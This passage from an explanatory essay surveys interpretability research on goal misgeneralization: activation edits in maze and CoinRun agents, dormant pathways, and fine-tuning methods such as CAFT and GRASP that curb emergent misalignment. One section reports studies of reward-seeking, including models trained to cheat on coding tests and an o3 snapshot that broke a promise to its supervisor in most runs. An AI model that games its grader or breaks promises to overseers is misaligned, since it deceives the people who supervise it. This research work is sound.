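Here p₁ to pₜ are the probabilities of each correct move along the shortest route to the square. On 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These scores aren't success rates; if every correct move had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would have about a 1.3% chance of making ten in a row, although it could also reach the square by a detour.

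The edits made the mouse more likely to reach squares at any distance from its usual route to the corner, but distant squares were still harder to target. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways to track cheese that the researchers hadn't found. They also tuned the size of the edits by hand. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* that an edit can succeed without reproducing the activations a network would naturally have.

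A second kind of edit changed the whole layer. The researchers recorded its activations with the mouse at the start of a maze, once with the cheese and once without, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector throughout the maze made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese, and often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding it had no noticeable effect. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position, so the vector represents cheese at a particular place rather than cheese in general.

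They made a "top-right vector" in a similar way, by comparing a maze with a version altered to let the mouse get farther into the top-right corner. Adding the vector drew the mouse towards that corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away. Adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced the effects of both changes.

These results fit an agent that is drawn to both the cheese and the corner. For such an agent, it is more useful to ask how strongly each place attracts it in a given maze than which one is its goal. Finding channels for the cheese did not answer this, because the network has them even though the mouse often goes elsewhere. The redirected mouse also sometimes ignored the location the researchers had chosen. Editing channel 55 seems to change where the network locates the cheese, but later layers still determine whether the mouse goes there. The edit can therefore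 substitute for a maze with moved cheese, but researchers still have to watch where the mouse goes to learn how strongly the cheese attracts it.

The layer also matters. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines the same network's last convolutional layer, where several channels seem to represent a direction to move. It identifies channel 121 by comparing two mazes that differed by a single wall, with the way to the cheese up in one and right in the other. In mazes like those in training, when this channel's total activation was high, the cheese was almost certainly up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in about 95% of cases with a high total, but usually away from the cheese. A similar channel for "right" pointed to the cheese in only 33% of such cases and to the corner in 67%.

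Someone who saw these channels only on training mazes could label them "the cheese is up" or "the corner is up" equally well. Editing them changes the mouse's direction but doesn't show which of the two it was following. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is rarely useful, setting channel 121 to zero raised the mouse's success rate at finding the cheese from 40% to 52%. In CoinRun, the agent reaches both goals by moving right on ordinary levels, so editing a "move right" feature near the output wouldn't show which goal it was following either.

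### Changing what a model believes

Researchers can also change an internal representation through further training, without having to find a direction. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduces its method with the CoinRun agent and applies it to language models. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking if it tries to please the grader. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves like one that tries to do what the developers intend.

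They separate the two goals by giving the model false beliefs. One copy of the model trains on invented news articles, memos and other documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite. A second copy trains on documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then do the same coding tasks. For a style f, such as building lists with a compact expression instead of a loop, the measure is

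grader gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f and users don't) − (rate of f when users want f and the grader doesn't)

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 1, or 100 percentage points, and one that always follows users has a gap of −1. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also sets the grader against OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Each copy trained on about 4,600 documents for each of its two parties. The documents describe what each party prefers but never show an AI system acting on those preferences, because the model might imitate that behavior.

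The test needs the opposing preferences. In earlier trials, Højmark and colleagues changed the model's belief about only one party, and the behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever party they chose. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured a certain style, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Changing the model's belief about one party had also changed its belief about the other, so the test couldn't show which party the model was trying to please.

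They then tested the method on three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please a different party. On short programming tasks, each version favoured the party it was trained to please. The version trained to please the grader favoured it over users by 81 points. The results were less convincing for the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on the other three sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training and the original model's existing preference for the grader. Two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests provided a more independent check. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the model based on gpt-oss-120b, up from 33 for the original model. For the model based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15.

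The main experiment used four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. It required 36 retrained copies of each snapshot, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairs of parties and two directions per pair. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the preference for the grader grew during training, while preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

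Højmark and colleagues also set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its work only by using it. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time after reading documents that described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9% of the time after reading documents that described it as rewarding honesty. For an early snapshot, the rates were 40% and 24%. The late snapshot's rate before reading any documents was close to 87%, so the gap came mostly from the honesty documents making it more honest.

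This method doesn't require an environment in which the grader makes mistakes, or finding the grader in the activations. It relies on pretraining to separate the goals, since a capable language model already has different concepts for its users, its developers and whatever scores its answers. The method wouldn't work on a CoinRun agent, which can't read documents about where coins are. It also still tests behaviour, and does so on retrained copies that may differ from the original in other ways. Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents and training many times before the results were reliable, so a failure to find a gap in a new model might be due to the documents.

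Anthropic has tried something closer to the original idea with its model Claude Fable 5. Højmark and colleagues report that steering the model's activations against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is good evidence that the model used that representation. It doesn't show whether the model would follow the grader over its developers if the two conflicted, because a model whose goal is just to do the task well may also use its representation of the grader to work out what the task requires.

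## Do successful edits show what the network ordinarily does?

Suppose a researcher removes the coin from a CoinRun agent's activations on an ordinary frame, and the agent still runs right. The agent may still rely on the coin when its activations aren't edited. The coin and the end of the level always occurred together in training, so the later layers were never trained on activations that contain one without the other. After the edit, the agent may have kept running because of a computation that plays no part in its ordinary behaviour.

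Adding one unit to the earlier two-number network shows how this could happen. Take the version that responds only to the coin, with readout (1, 0), and call its two activations a₁ and a₂. The extra unit computes

u = max(0, a₂ − 3a₁ − 1)

and adds u/2 to the output. On the training activations, (0, 0) and (1, 3), u is zero, so the network still gets its answers from the coin alone. If a researcher removes the first number from (1, 3), the activations become (0, 3), u becomes 2, and the output stays at 1. The network now looks as though it had been responding to the level end all along. Training wouldn't necessarily remove such a unit, because gradient descent doesn't adjust a unit that is silent on every training example.

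### A patch that works through a dormant pathway

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda construct an example in which an edit has exactly the expected effect for the wrong reason. Their network receives a number x, computes three activations, (x, 0, x), and outputs

0 × (first) + 2 × (second) + 1 × (third) = x

The first activation is disconnected because it varies with x but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is always zero but would change the output if it weren't. Only the third carries x to the output.

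Now suppose x is 1, and a researcher takes the value along the direction (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) from a run where x was 5 and swaps it in. This direction is halfway between the disconnected activation and the dormant one. The swap turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as the researcher would expect if the direction carried x. But the third activation hasn't changed. The edit used variation in an activation the network ignores to switch on one that is normally off.

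The three researchers found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model. The model had to supply the name missing from the end of a sentence. In one example, Mary and John go to a shop and John then gives milk to someone, so the right answer is "Mary". The researchers swapped in activations from a sentence with the first two names reversed, which should make the model favour "John". They chose the direction for the swap with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until swapping along it changes the output as intended.

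They tried this in an MLP layer and in the residual stream. An MLP layer processes each token position separately, and earlier work had found that this one contributed little to the task. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100% the preference is gone, and above that the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

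| What they swapped | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that the layer's output ignores, and swapping the layer's whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction in the residual stream had neither problem. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP layer's weights with random numbers and still found a direction there, with an even stronger effect. This is good evidence that finding such a direction needn't reveal anything the layer has learned. They expect to find one in almost any MLP layer between two parts of a model that communicate through the residual stream, and they recommend searching in the residual stream instead.

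Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that this geometry will be common but deny that it is an illusion. The group, which includes developers of DAS, argues that a network's natural activations usually vary in some directions that later layers ignore, so even a correct direction can have a disconnected part. To illustrate this, they take the third activation of the small network, which really does carry x, and remove the disconnected part of its direction. Swapping from 5 into 1 then gives only 1.8. (That figure depends on leaving the shortened direction at less than length 1. If it is rescaled to length 1, the swap gives 5 again, so the example is weaker than it looks, though the general point about geometry still holds.)

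Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from real models weak. The edit with the 46.7% effect in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such a shift is large for one component, since three like it would change the answer. Makelov and colleagues also ran a second experiment on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, fitting each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction would probably not work for other facts.

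Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction in their small network is somewhat artificial. If someone describes its activations with rotated axes, the misleading direction becomes the one that carries x. They also admit that nobody has settled how to define the true explanation of a network's behaviour. The two groups therefore agree on most of the algebra and mainly dispute what a researcher can conclude from a successful edit.

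### Harmless and misleading divergence

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) measured how often common edits produce unnatural activations. They tested three methods on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping along directions found with DAS. With all three methods, the edited activations differed from natural ones more than one natural sample differed from another. As Grant and colleagues point out, this doesn't make the conclusions of such experiments wrong.

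They also prove that swapping individual numbers between natural activations is guaranteed to stay in the natural set only if every combination of the natural values is itself natural. In the two-number network, the natural activations are (0, 0) and (1, 3), so swapping one number produces (1, 0) or (0, 3), which never occur naturally. Any swap that separates the coin from the level end therefore leaves the natural set. A better editing technique can't avoid this, because the separation itself makes the activation unnatural.

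Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect the later computation, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway. In one of their examples, a small network labels an input A if any of three units is active. Natural A inputs activate the first unit or the second, and natural B inputs activate none. The researchers add the average difference between A and B to two B inputs, and the network labels both as A. For one input, the first unit becomes active, as it does for some natural A inputs. For the other, only the third unit becomes active, which no natural input activates. Someone who looked only at the labels would count both edits as successes.

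They extend this example to show that an edit can pass every test in one context and fail in another. The edited input keeps the label A until a separate context signal rises above 0.75, then switches to a third label, C. Without the edit, the signal would have to reach 1 to produce the label C.

Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS to make edits more natural. When an edit is meant to produce a particular combination of values for two variables, they average the natural activations that have that combination and penalise the edit for being far from the average. In their language-model experiment, a small penalty made the edited activations more natural without reducing accuracy. But few prompts in the original data had the required combinations, so they generated new prompts. A researcher with only ordinary CoinRun levels has no natural activations that combine "level end" with "no coin".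 Generating one would mean building a level with no coin at the end, which the edit was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Planting hidden pathways to test the tests

Researchers usually can't check whether an edit worked for the wrong reason, because they don't know the network's real mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by adding hidden pathways themselves to four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In one task, the model chooses "is" or "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chooses "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that".

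Each planted unit computes

max(0, u·x − b)

where x is the input to one of the model's later layers and u is a fixed direction. Liu and Chen set b slightly above the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt, so the unit is silent on all of them and the model's answers don't change. An edit at an earlier layer can push u·x above b and activate the unit, which then influences the answer. To find out whether a successful edit depended on the planted units, the researchers switched them off and checked whether the answer changed back. If it did, they counted the edit as a wrong-mechanism success.

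Some pathways used new units or pushed existing neurons outside their normal range. Others spread their effect over 128 neurons and kept each within its normal range, so only the combination of values was unusual.

Liu and Chen then compared several ways to detect wrong-mechanism successes without knowing about the planted units. They scored each method by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success than to a randomly chosen genuine one. Suppose two wrong-mechanism successes score 0.9 and 0.4, and two genuine ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The method ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the method tends to score genuine successes higher. Li and colleagues used the same measure for their parentheses networks.

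An obvious method is to measure the distance from the edited activation to the nearest natural one. Liu and Chen's own method looks at the later layers instead:

1. Run the model on ordinary prompts and record the normal range of each later neuron for each answer.
2. Run it with the edit, and note the answer and how strongly the model prefers it.
3. Repeat the edited run, but force every later neuron to stay within its normal range for that answer.
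4. Measure how much of the preference disappears, as a fraction of the typical preference on ordinary prompts.

A variant first adjusts the activations in each later layer to resemble similar activations from ordinary runs. This can also remove unusual combinations. The table gives the range of average AUROCs across the models and tasks.

| Method | Some neurons leave their normal range | Only the combination is unusual |
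|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Forcing neurons into their normal range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Adjusting combinations first | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural activations was often worse than guessing at identifying which successful edits worked through the model's own mechanism, because edits that worked through the wrong mechanism tended to be closer to natural activations. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit can be enough to trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger one.

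The high scores in the middle column are less impressive than they look, because forcing neurons into their normal range is almost the same as switching those pathways off. Liu and Chen treat them as a sanity check. The last column is the real test, where the basic method scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Adjusting combinations beforehand raised its scores to at least 0.73 in most cases, but on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B no method was reliably better than guessing.

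Searching for an edit by its effect on behaviour makes the problem worse. When Liu and Chen ran DAS on models with the more visible pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly through those pathways. On the "is" or "are" task, the share was at most about 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers cut the share on the pronoun task from nearly all to under 5%. However, when they also barred DAS from the directions that carried the genuine signal, the remaining successes still came almost entirely through the planted pathways. Searching a CoinRun agent for a direction that makes it stop running right would carry the same risk.

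Liu and Chen also looked for hidden pathways in models they hadn't altered. With ordinary editing methods, at most 0.8% of successful edits in any model and task relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. When they barred DAS from using the most important directions in Pythia-6.9B, none of its 2,232 successful edits did. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where 49 of 154 successful edits from this restricted search relied on such neurons in the "is" or "are" task. Liu and Chen call these candidate hidden pathways, because nobody knows the model's true mechanism.

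These results are reassuring about individual neurons but provide almost no evidence about unusual combinations. Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to models with planted pathways. Among edits that succeeded through the wrong mechanism, it detected 80% to 94% of those in which neurons left their normal range and at most 2.6% of those in which they did not. The tasks were also easier than CoinRun in that ordinary prompts contain both singular and plural subjects, and both kings and queens, so an edit can change one into the other without creating a combination that never occurs.

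### A moved coin is unfamiliar too

A level with a moved coin also puts the network in a state it never reached in training. If a dormant pathway responds to that state, it helps determine where the agent goes. An edit that activates the same pathway might therefore give the right prediction, even though it misrepresents how the agent plays ordinary levels.

The two-number network with the extra unit is an example. On training data, its output depends only on the coin. But if a real level end without a coin produces the activations (0, 3), the network will output 1, just as it did after the edit. Someone who dismissed the extra unit as unnatural would wrongly predict 0. The single-layer parentheses networks that classified new strings by their first character may be a real example, since that rule had no detectable effect on familiar strings.

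This reply is convincing if the aim is to predict what an agent will do, and Koch and colleagues and Shah and colleagues define an agent's goal in those terms. But it doesn't support a claim about which feature the agent uses on ordinary levels. Liu and Chen likewise say their test is meant for claims about a model's natural mechanism, and that activity outside the normal range may be acceptable for other claims. Their test might even flag the agent's real behaviour on a level where the coin has been moved, because such a level could push neurons outside the ranges recorded in training.

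To predict behaviour, then, an edited activation doesn't have to be natural. It has to resemble the activation that the changed level would produce.

### When an edit resembles a real change

Requiring an edited state to match an ordinary one exactly would be too strict. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove under certain assumptions that adding a direction to a language model's activations almost never produces a state that any prompt could produce. Prompts form a countable set, while activations can vary continuously, so an edit is very unlikely to land exactly on a reachable state. But the theorem doesn't give the distance to the nearest reachable state, and a tiny difference may have no effect on behaviour.

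A more useful requirement is that the edit change everything in the network that moving the coin would change. Moving the coin in the image can affect every part of the network that detects it, while editing a few channels leaves the other parts as they were. This may be why real cheese redirected the maze mouse better than the channel edits that Mini and colleagues tried.

A partial edit can also leave one part of the network indicating a coin and another indicating none, a conflict that no level would produce. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls this spoofing and treats it as a separate source of the effects researchers measure when they remove a component. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show that the measured effect of a patch also includes interactions with the state of other components. They prove that these interactions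 grow with the distance between the original and patched activations, and are negligible if the network is nearly linear between the two. This is a reason to prefer small edits, although Liu and Chen's results show that a small edit can still work through the wrong pathway.

An edit can also mislead by replacing the signal that earlier layers would ordinarily produce. If a CoinRun agent detects coins mainly when they are next to a wall, a coin in the middle of a level will produce only a weak signal. An edit that raises that signal to full strength would make coins seem to influence the agent more than they ordinarily do.

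Some researchers check their edits by comparing them with the normal variation in activations. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the edited activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long, both within the normal range. This is weak evidence that the edits used the right mechanism, given how poorly distance performed in Liu and Chen's tests. In a better control from the same study, patching one token position restored 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, while an equally unusual patch at the next position restored none. This makes general disruption an unlikely explanation, but the first patch could still have used a hidden pathway.

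The most direct check is to build a few levels with the coin moved and compare the activations they produce with the edited ones, especially in the layers after the edit. The agent's action probabilities should match too. A researcher could also adapt Liu and Chen's test by recording each neuron's range on the moved-coin levels instead of the ordinary ones. If forcing the neurons into those ranges changed the edited agent's behaviour, the edit would depend on activity that the real change doesn't produce.

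Anyone who has such levels can watch the agent instead, so this check is mainly useful for validating an editing method before applying it to features that nobody can separate in the input. The method might still fail on those features, because a network can represent them differently.

Ordinary CoinRun levels allow a limited version of the check. A few frames show the coin before the wall comes into view, so a researcher could remove the wall from the activations of a later frame and see whether the result resembles the activations from those earlier frames. The match wouldn't be perfect, because the coin is closer to the character in the later frame. Removing the coin and leaving the wall is more useful for predicting whether the agent will run past a moved coin, but ordinary levels contain hardly any frames that show the wall without the coin for comparison.

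## Can training itself be kept from adopting the proxy?

The CoinRun agent's designers wanted it to go for the coin. If they could find the network's representation of the end of the level, they could try to stop training from using it, so that the agent would have to rely on the coin. This approach changes what the network learns, whereas SHIFT removes features from a classifier that has already been trained. Unlike minimising regret, this approach doesn't need levels that separate the two goals.

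The two-number network shows how this could work. Any readout with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 fits its training data, and ordinary training from zero produces one that relies mostly on the level end. A researcher who knows that the second number represents the level end could change this in several ways:

- Ablate the second number during training. The network then receives (1, 0) instead of (1, 3), so only w₁ grows, and training ends at (1, 0).
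- Leave the activations alone but set the gradient for w₂ to zero. Again only w₁ grows, and training ends at (1, 0).
- Add a penalty of λw₂² to the error. Of all the readouts that fit perfectly, only (1, 0) avoids the penalty.

Ablation and gradient blocking give different results if the network already uses the second number, the level end. Suppose the weights start at (0, 0.2). Training with ablation ends at (1, 0.2), so when the researcher stops ablating, the output on (1, 3) is 1.6 instead of 1. Blocking the gradient prevents new reliance on the level end but leaves the old reliance in place. Training with the gradient blocked ends at (0.4, 0.2), which gives the right output but still responds more to the level end alone (0.6) than to the coin alone (0.4).

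The researcher needs a direction that separates the two features. If they have only the merged direction, (1, 3), ablating it or blocking its gradient would stop the network from learning anything.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues introduced the ablation approach for language models in 2025 as concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT). It starts with a model already fine-tuned in the ordinary way. Principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder is used to compare this model's activations with the original model's and find candidate directions. A person interprets these directions and chooses which to remove. The second fine-tuning starts again from the original model and uses a projection to remove the chosen directions from its activations. The finished model runs without the projection.

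Researchers often test such methods on emergent misalignment. A language model fine-tuned to write code with hidden security flaws may also start giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The intended goal in these experiments, "write insecure code," and the unintended one, "be malicious," both fit the training examples but call for different answers elsewhere. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, report that CAFT reduced this misalignment about tenfold in one 32-billion-parameter model and about sixfold in another model.

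The human judgement is essential. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that removing the leading principal components without interpreting them eliminated the misalignment but also destroyed the intended task. Nadaf adds that including 100 harmless examples in the training data worked as well as CAFT, so the method is mainly useful when developers can't change the data. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, also got their best overall results by mixing in carefully selected examples.

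Some pairs of features are hard to separate even with a good direction. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf found directions for a reckless persona by having a model read the same text after prompts that described the speaker as reckless or cautious. Removing these directions while the model trained on bad advice cut misaligned answers on other topics from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained to give. The scoring may partly explain this, since Nadaf measured both outcomes with the same alignment scale. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, likewise found that misalignment from bad medical advice was inseparable from learning the task, whereas with insecure code they could often avoid misalignment by stopping training early.

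Training can also counteract the constraint. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) penalised changes during fine-tuning that moved selected autoencoder features past their original levels in the direction associated with misalignment. Averaged over six kinds of harmful training data, this reduced misalignment by 93% and performance on the training task by about 4%. With longer training the misalignment came back, apparently through other features or layers. When Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a persona direction throughout training on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50% in a smaller model and from 19% to 28% in a larger one. They suggest that training compensated by pushing the model further towards the persona.

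### Penalising reliance on a feature

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tested the penalty approach on perfectly correlated features. Their training objective is

task loss + λ × average of ν(z, v)²

where z is a layer's activations, v is the direction of the unwanted feature, and ν is the attribution, a measure of how much the output responds to changes along v. In the two-number network, with v = (0, 1) and the rate of change as the attribution, ν is w₂ and the penalty is λw₂².

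They applied this to photographs in which the type of bird always matched the background, as in the DivDis experiment. Starting from DINOv2, an extensively pretrained image model, they raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background to its ceiling. They did the same with confounded chest X-rays, where they also automated the search for unwanted features in a sparse autoencoder. This is strong evidence that a constraint on internals can determine which features a network learns when the task labels don't distinguish between them.

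The direction v still has to come from a source other than a probe trained on the matched photographs. Earlier training helps if it included the two features separately. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) correlated the past tense with the passive voice in a training dataset. Autoencoders trained on large collections of general text recovered the past tense far better than those trained on the correlated data.

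A CoinRun agent has no such earlier training, and its proxy may not correspond to a feature that researchers can block. They might find how its activations represent the wall and prevent training from using that representation, but the agent could still learn to move right whatever it sees. That policy doesn't depend on detecting the wall or the coin, and it earns the full reward on ordinary levels as long as the agent survives. Researchers can't block moving right, because the agent has to move right to reach the coin.

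### Finding the direction in the weight update

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, propose a way to find the unwanted direction without anyone having to name it. Their method, GRASP, is designed for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that keeps the original weight matrices fixed and learns a correction ΔW to each. We can write any such correction as

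ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where the u's and v's are directions of length 1 and σ₁ is the largest of the σ's, which are called singular values. Each term reads the incoming activations along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u. GRASP has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.
2. For each weight matrix, record the top pair of directions, u₁ and v₁.
3. Discard the corrections and fine-tune the original model again, replacing each gradient g with g − (u₁ᵀgv₁)u₁v₁ᵀ.

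The subtraction blocks one kind of change to each matrix and allows all the others. It also doesn't remove any use the model already made of the blocked directions.

To show that the top pair represents the unwanted factor, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues split the gradient for each training example i into a part from the spurious factor S and a part from the task T. They make three assumptions:

- Coherence: the spurious part is αᵢu_Sv_Sᵀ. It pushes the weights in the same direction on every example, and only its strength, αᵢ, varies. The average strength is ᾱ.
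- Task complexity: the task part is an average, μ, plus random variation with a typical size of at most τ. The average is spread about evenly over r directions, as it might be for a task with many subtopics.
- Surprise: ᾱ is much larger than both ‖μ‖, the overall size of the task's average gradient, and τ/√N, where N is the number of examples. The reasoning is that a pretrained model doesn't expect the spurious factor to accompany the task, so it has more to learn about that connection than about the task.

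Under these assumptions, they prove that

|u₁·u_S| × |v₁·v_S| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ‖/(ᾱ√r) − (a term proportional to τ/(ᾱ√N))

The left side is 1 when GRASP finds exactly the right pair. Suppose ‖μ‖ is a tenth of ᾱ and r is 25. With many examples, the bound is 1 − 0.2/5 = 0.96, so the match is close. If ‖μ‖ were three times ᾱ, the bound would be −0.2, which is uninformative because the left side can't be negative.

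The proof uses the fact that ΔW is at least as strong along its top pair as along the spurious pair. The task is spread over r directions, so it contributes at most ‖μ‖/√r along any one pair. That contribution could weaken the spurious pair and strengthen a rival by up to this amount each, which explains the factor of 2. A second theorem shows that, under the same assumptions, the projection removes nearly all of the spurious part of later gradients and at most about 1/√r of the task's average gradient.

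### Results on three kinds of data

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues first trained a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code. The table shows how often the resulting models gave misaligned answers to general questions (excluding incoherent answers) and how often they wrote insecure code on new programming tasks. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Method | Misaligned answers | Insecure code |
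|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, autoencoder features | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Gradient blocking with a labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Gradient blocking with a labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The labelled direction came from the difference in activations between misaligned and aligned answers. Blocking it worked only briefly, whereas GRASP kept misalignment at zero as the model got better at the task. This may be because GRASP takes its directions from the changes that fine-tuning makes to the weights. Nadaf blocked gradients along persona directions taken from activations, which had little overlap with those changes, and misalignment was 26.6% with blocking and 26.7% without.

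In a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5%, or from about 22 in 800 to about 4. The model followed the style of its training data as closely as after ordinary fine-tuning, scoring 2.28 out of 5. Removing GRASP's directions from the activations instead, as CAFT would, preserved the task better, with a style score of 2.85, but left 1.3% of answers misaligned.

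The third dataset was financial advice from Reddit, of which 70% leaned politically right and the rest was neutral. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the estimated probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, and GRASP reduced it to 0.397. The model's financial advice scored 1.69 out of 5 before fine-tuning, 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 with GRASP, so the training made the model worse at the task it was meant to teach. A method that merely weakened the training could have produced both of GRASP's improvements over ordinary fine-tuning. None of the three comparisons blocked random directions as a control, which would have been useful.

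### What does surprise pick out?

The proof does not require S to be unwanted. It assumes only that one factor pushes the weights strongly and consistently, while another pushes them more weakly and with more variation. If the intended goal is the consistent, surprising factor, then by the same theorem GRASP will find and block it.

Suppose a developer wants to teach a model a new rule, such as always asking for confirmation before deleting a file, without also teaching it to write informally. The training examples come from many programmers writing in their usual informal styles. The rule is new to the model and the same in every example, while the styles vary and are what the model would expect from programmers, so GRASP will probably remove the rule instead of the informality.

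An unwanted feature can also be unsurprising. Gender was the proxy in the biographies of professors and nurses, but a language model has presumably already learned from pretraining to associate nurses with women. The surprise assumption would then fail for the feature the researchers wanted to remove.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues reasonably argue that data exhibiting a malicious persona should surprise the model, because safety training makes such personas less likely. They also point to an earlier experiment in which the same insecure code, presented as teaching material, did not produce broad misalignment. Both points support using surprise to find malicious personas, but not as a general test of what developers intend.

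They see it as an advantage that the theorem makes no claim when its assumptions fail, but the algorithm blocks the top pair of directions whether or not they hold. They suggest inspecting the directions first and checking for a large gap between the first and second singular values. The first was on average 2.3 times the second in the medical models and 2.8 times in the political models. Such a gap shows that one component dominates the weight update, but not whether it is the unwanted one. They have better evidence for insecure code, where blocking the top pair eliminated misalignment and preserved performance on the task. However, they learned this by asking the model questions unrelated to code, which are disambiguating examples.

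Without pretraining, the surprise criterion has no clear meaning. A CoinRun agent starts with random weights, so its weight update contains everything it has learned, including how to see platforms and jump over saws. The most consistent part of that update might encode moving right, which both goals require. In the two-number network, the top direction is (1, 3), so GRASP would block all learning. Pretraining the agent on levels with coins in varied places would make a coin always at the end surprising, but those levels would already teach it to go for the coin.

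### Who decides what is unintended?

In CAFT, a person decides which concepts the model shouldn't learn. They can consider the purpose of the training, but must recognise the unwanted concept among the candidates. GRASP leaves the choice to the training data and the pretrained model's expectations, so it could catch a problem nobody had thought of, as emergent misalignment once was. But people still influence the outcome, since Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets where they thought their assumptions plausibly held, and in each case already knew which factor they wanted to remove.

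The two approaches could be combined by having an automatic method propose directions and a person accept or reject them. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) divide the work similarly in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, using data that pair a preferred response with a rejected one. Their software lists the concepts that best distinguish the preferred responses, and the user chooses which ones the model should not learn. This works when people can tell what a proposed concept means, but they couldn't tell what a direction means if it merges the coin and the level end.

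Developers also need to check whether the intervention worked. They can't judge this from success on the training data. They can't judge it from a probe either, because Fel and colleagues could usually still read the unwanted concept from a network's activations after training had reduced the network's reliance on it.

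## Could internals leave the goal undetermined too?

A network's internals may contain no evidence that favours one goal over the other, although most of the methods so far rely on there being some to find. An agent's behaviour on ordinary CoinRun levels fits both getting the coin and reaching the end of the level, and a description of its internals might fit both as well.

### Many explanations of one small network

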